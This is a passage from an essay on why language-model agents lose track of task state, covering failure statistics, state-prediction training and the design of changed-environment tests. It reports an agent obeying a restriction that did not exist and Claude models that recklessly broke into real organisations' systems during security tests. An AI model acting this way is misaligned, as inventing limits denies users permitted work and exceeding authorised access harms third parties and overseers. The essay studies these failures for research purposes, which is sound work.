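| The agent didn't find, combine or retain the facts | 30.2% |
| It took no suitable action, or didn't adjust its approach | 21.3% |
| It followed a restriction that didn't exist | 18.9% |
| It made an error about the state or failed to update it | 6.4% |
| It carried out an action incorrectly | 2.0% |
| The record didn't show what went wrong | 21.3% |

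Part of the difference from *SIMMER* comes from the tasks. In *SIMMER*, a cook planning 25 actions without feedback had many chances to lose track of an object. *OptionWorld*'s assistants could look up records again, and the simulation rejected actions that weren't allowed. But they also had to discover what needed doing, which gave them many more chances to miss a fact than in *SIMMER*, which supplied the task and a full description of the kitchen.

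The way failures were labeled explains much of the rest. An agent that reads a fact and later loses it has failed to keep track of the situation, but its failure is counted in the first row. The third row can also include failures of this kind. In one case, an office rejected Qwen's request for a rent review. Qwen guessed that a record was missing and made a note to try again when the record arrived. Five days later Qwen was still waiting, although nobody had asked for another record. The reviewers labeled this a self-imposed restriction, but Qwen was also acting on a false belief about what it was waiting for.

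*OptionWorld* describes the three most common problems it reports as shortcomings in "maintaining task state". Such shortcomings make up 70% of the classified failures on this broad definition and 6.4% on the narrow one. Neither number measures how many failures a better situation model would prevent.

Changing one thing and rerunning the agent is more informative than labelling. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers gave a Qwen model a note that wrongly said it couldn't contact anyone about a problem. The model made a permitted inquiry in 5 of 60 trials with this note, and in all 60 after they corrected it. In this case, a false belief about the rules clearly stopped the model from inquiring.

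### Training agents to predict the next state

If agents fail because they don't represent the situation, training them to represent it should help. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried this with small models on three puzzles: Sudoku, Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) and FrozenLake (crossing a grid).

The model first played the game, describing the current state and predicting the next one before each move. The researchers replaced its descriptions and predictions with the true states and trained it on the corrected record. Then they used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. These are the success rates of a model with 1.5 billion parameters:

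| Training | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 17% | 2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 26% | 22% | 0% |
| The same, with the state described more clearly | 53% | 28% | 39% |
| The same, after learning to predict states | 60% | 71% | 60% |

Most of the gain in Sokoban came from giving the model the coordinates of the player, boxes and targets, while most of the gain in FrozenLake came from learning to predict states. The accuracy of the training data also mattered. When Chen and colleagues trained the Sokoban model on its own uncorrected descriptions and predictions, it succeeded only 39% of the time, less often than without this training.

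These games were unfamiliar only at the start, because the models then trained on them for 1,000 steps. What they learned didn't carry over to a different game. A model trained on Sokoban solved 16% of FrozenLake puzzles, slightly fewer than a model with no training. Each result also comes from a single training run.

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, found the same limit on a larger scale. They used reinforcement learning to train each agent in one of five environments, then tested it in all five. Scores rose by as much as 79 points in the environment where an agent had trained, but by about 3 points on average in the others. One agent trained in a game that listed the available actions at every step, and its score on a shopping website without such a list fell from 29 to 10.

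Their failures also changed. On the shopping site, 4% of errors by agents trained on that site involved an inconsistent state or memory, compared with 22% for agents trained elsewhere, which also failed much more often. Another language model assigned these labels, so they have the same weakness as any single-label count. But the comparison is fairer than the one between *SIMMER* and *OptionWorld*, because the website and the labels were the same for both groups.

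### When the instruction is wrong about the environment

Instructions sometimes describe the situation incorrectly. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during security tests. In September 2026, Anthropic added a fourth case and assessed the models' behaviour in all four. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they did.

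This could be a failure to represent the situation. If a model never represented the possibility that the systems might be real, it was following its instructions correctly but had the situation wrong. But the word "discounted" suggests that the evidence did affect the model's reasoning and was given too little weight.

The model may also have trusted the instruction too much. Some trust is reasonable because operators usually describe the environment truthfully. The project agents that followed false directives made a similar mistake, since their own transcripts contradicted the directives. In both cases, the agent had the evidence for a correct situation model but let a false statement override it.

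Anthropic's conclusion points to both excessive trust and recklessness. A better situation model would help with excessive trust, but it wouldn't make a model cautious when it is unsure. Recklessness doesn't require a false belief. Even a model that was 90% sure it was in a simulation should have stopped to check, because there was a 10% chance that it would be breaking into a stranger's computer.

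Researchers could separate these explanations in a properly isolated copy of the test. Just before the critical step, they would ask a copy of the model how likely it is that the systems are real. They would then correct the false statement and see whether the model stops. A model that stops only after the correction was relying on the instruction, while a model that continues despite saying the systems may well be real is reckless.

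The four cases don't show how often models behave this way. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic's first search, of 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth case, and that a wider search of 481 million found no cases beyond the four. But in most of those transcripts, the model was probably never in this position. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate.

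### Success in games without instructions

Recent models have become much better at figuring out unfamiliar environments. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of new games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the games, but leading models scored under 1%. By November, the best models had largely solved them.

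This is strong evidence that language models can do more than repeat routines from training. To win an unfamiliar game, a model has to learn how its actions affect the game and use what it has learned. The results also make it risky to apply the findings about small puzzle-playing models to the leading models.

But winning these games isn't the same as following instructions, because the games contain none. The model never has to leave something alone because a user asked it to, or decide whether a statement in its prompt is still true. A wrong move makes it somewhat less efficient but harms nobody. Being good at finding ways to win could even make a model more likely to get around a restriction that blocks its goal.

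### Designing a changed-environment test

A changed environment tests instruction following only if the change affects what the instruction requires. Suppose an agent is told to "archive the finished reports, but leave any that are under review". In the familiar version, all the finished reports are in one folder and the agent can archive everything in it. In the changed version, a colleague reopens one of those reports for review.

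1. Write down what a learned routine would do and what the correct state requires. If they lead to the same action, choose another change. Here, the routine archives the reopened report and the correct action leaves it.
2. Make sure the agent could know about the change. Show the reopening in a log that the agent reads before it acts, or the test will measure luck.
3. Match each changed episode with an unchanged one of the same length, and with one where something irrelevant changes. Otherwise the agent may do worse just because the episode is longer or more surprising.
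4. Vary one thing at a time. Change where things stand in one set of episodes, how the environment works in another, and whether the prompt describes it truthfully in a third. The taxi model had learned the streets and lost its place, and a mixed test would have hidden that.
5. Reach the same state by different routes. A report that someone reopened, closed and reopened needs the same treatment as one that someone reopened once.
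6. Copy the conversation before the critical action. In one copy, ask which reports are under review. In another, supply the correct list and let the agent continue. Include an unrelated format instruction in every version.
7. Score what happened to the files, including any damage the instruction didn't mention, and allow more than one label for each failure. Check that the environment really is isolated, whatever the prompt says.

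These invented success rates show how to read the results:

| Unchanged | Changed | Changed, with the correct list | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 93% | 95% | The agent kept track of this change or looked it up in time |
| 95% | 40% | 92% | It lacked the relevant state or didn't retrieve it |
| 95% | 40% | 45% | It had the state but ignored it, or misunderstood the instruction |

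The number of episodes matters most when the agent does well. An agent that makes no mistakes in 60 independent episodes could still have an error rate of almost 5%, which is too high if each error deletes someone's work.
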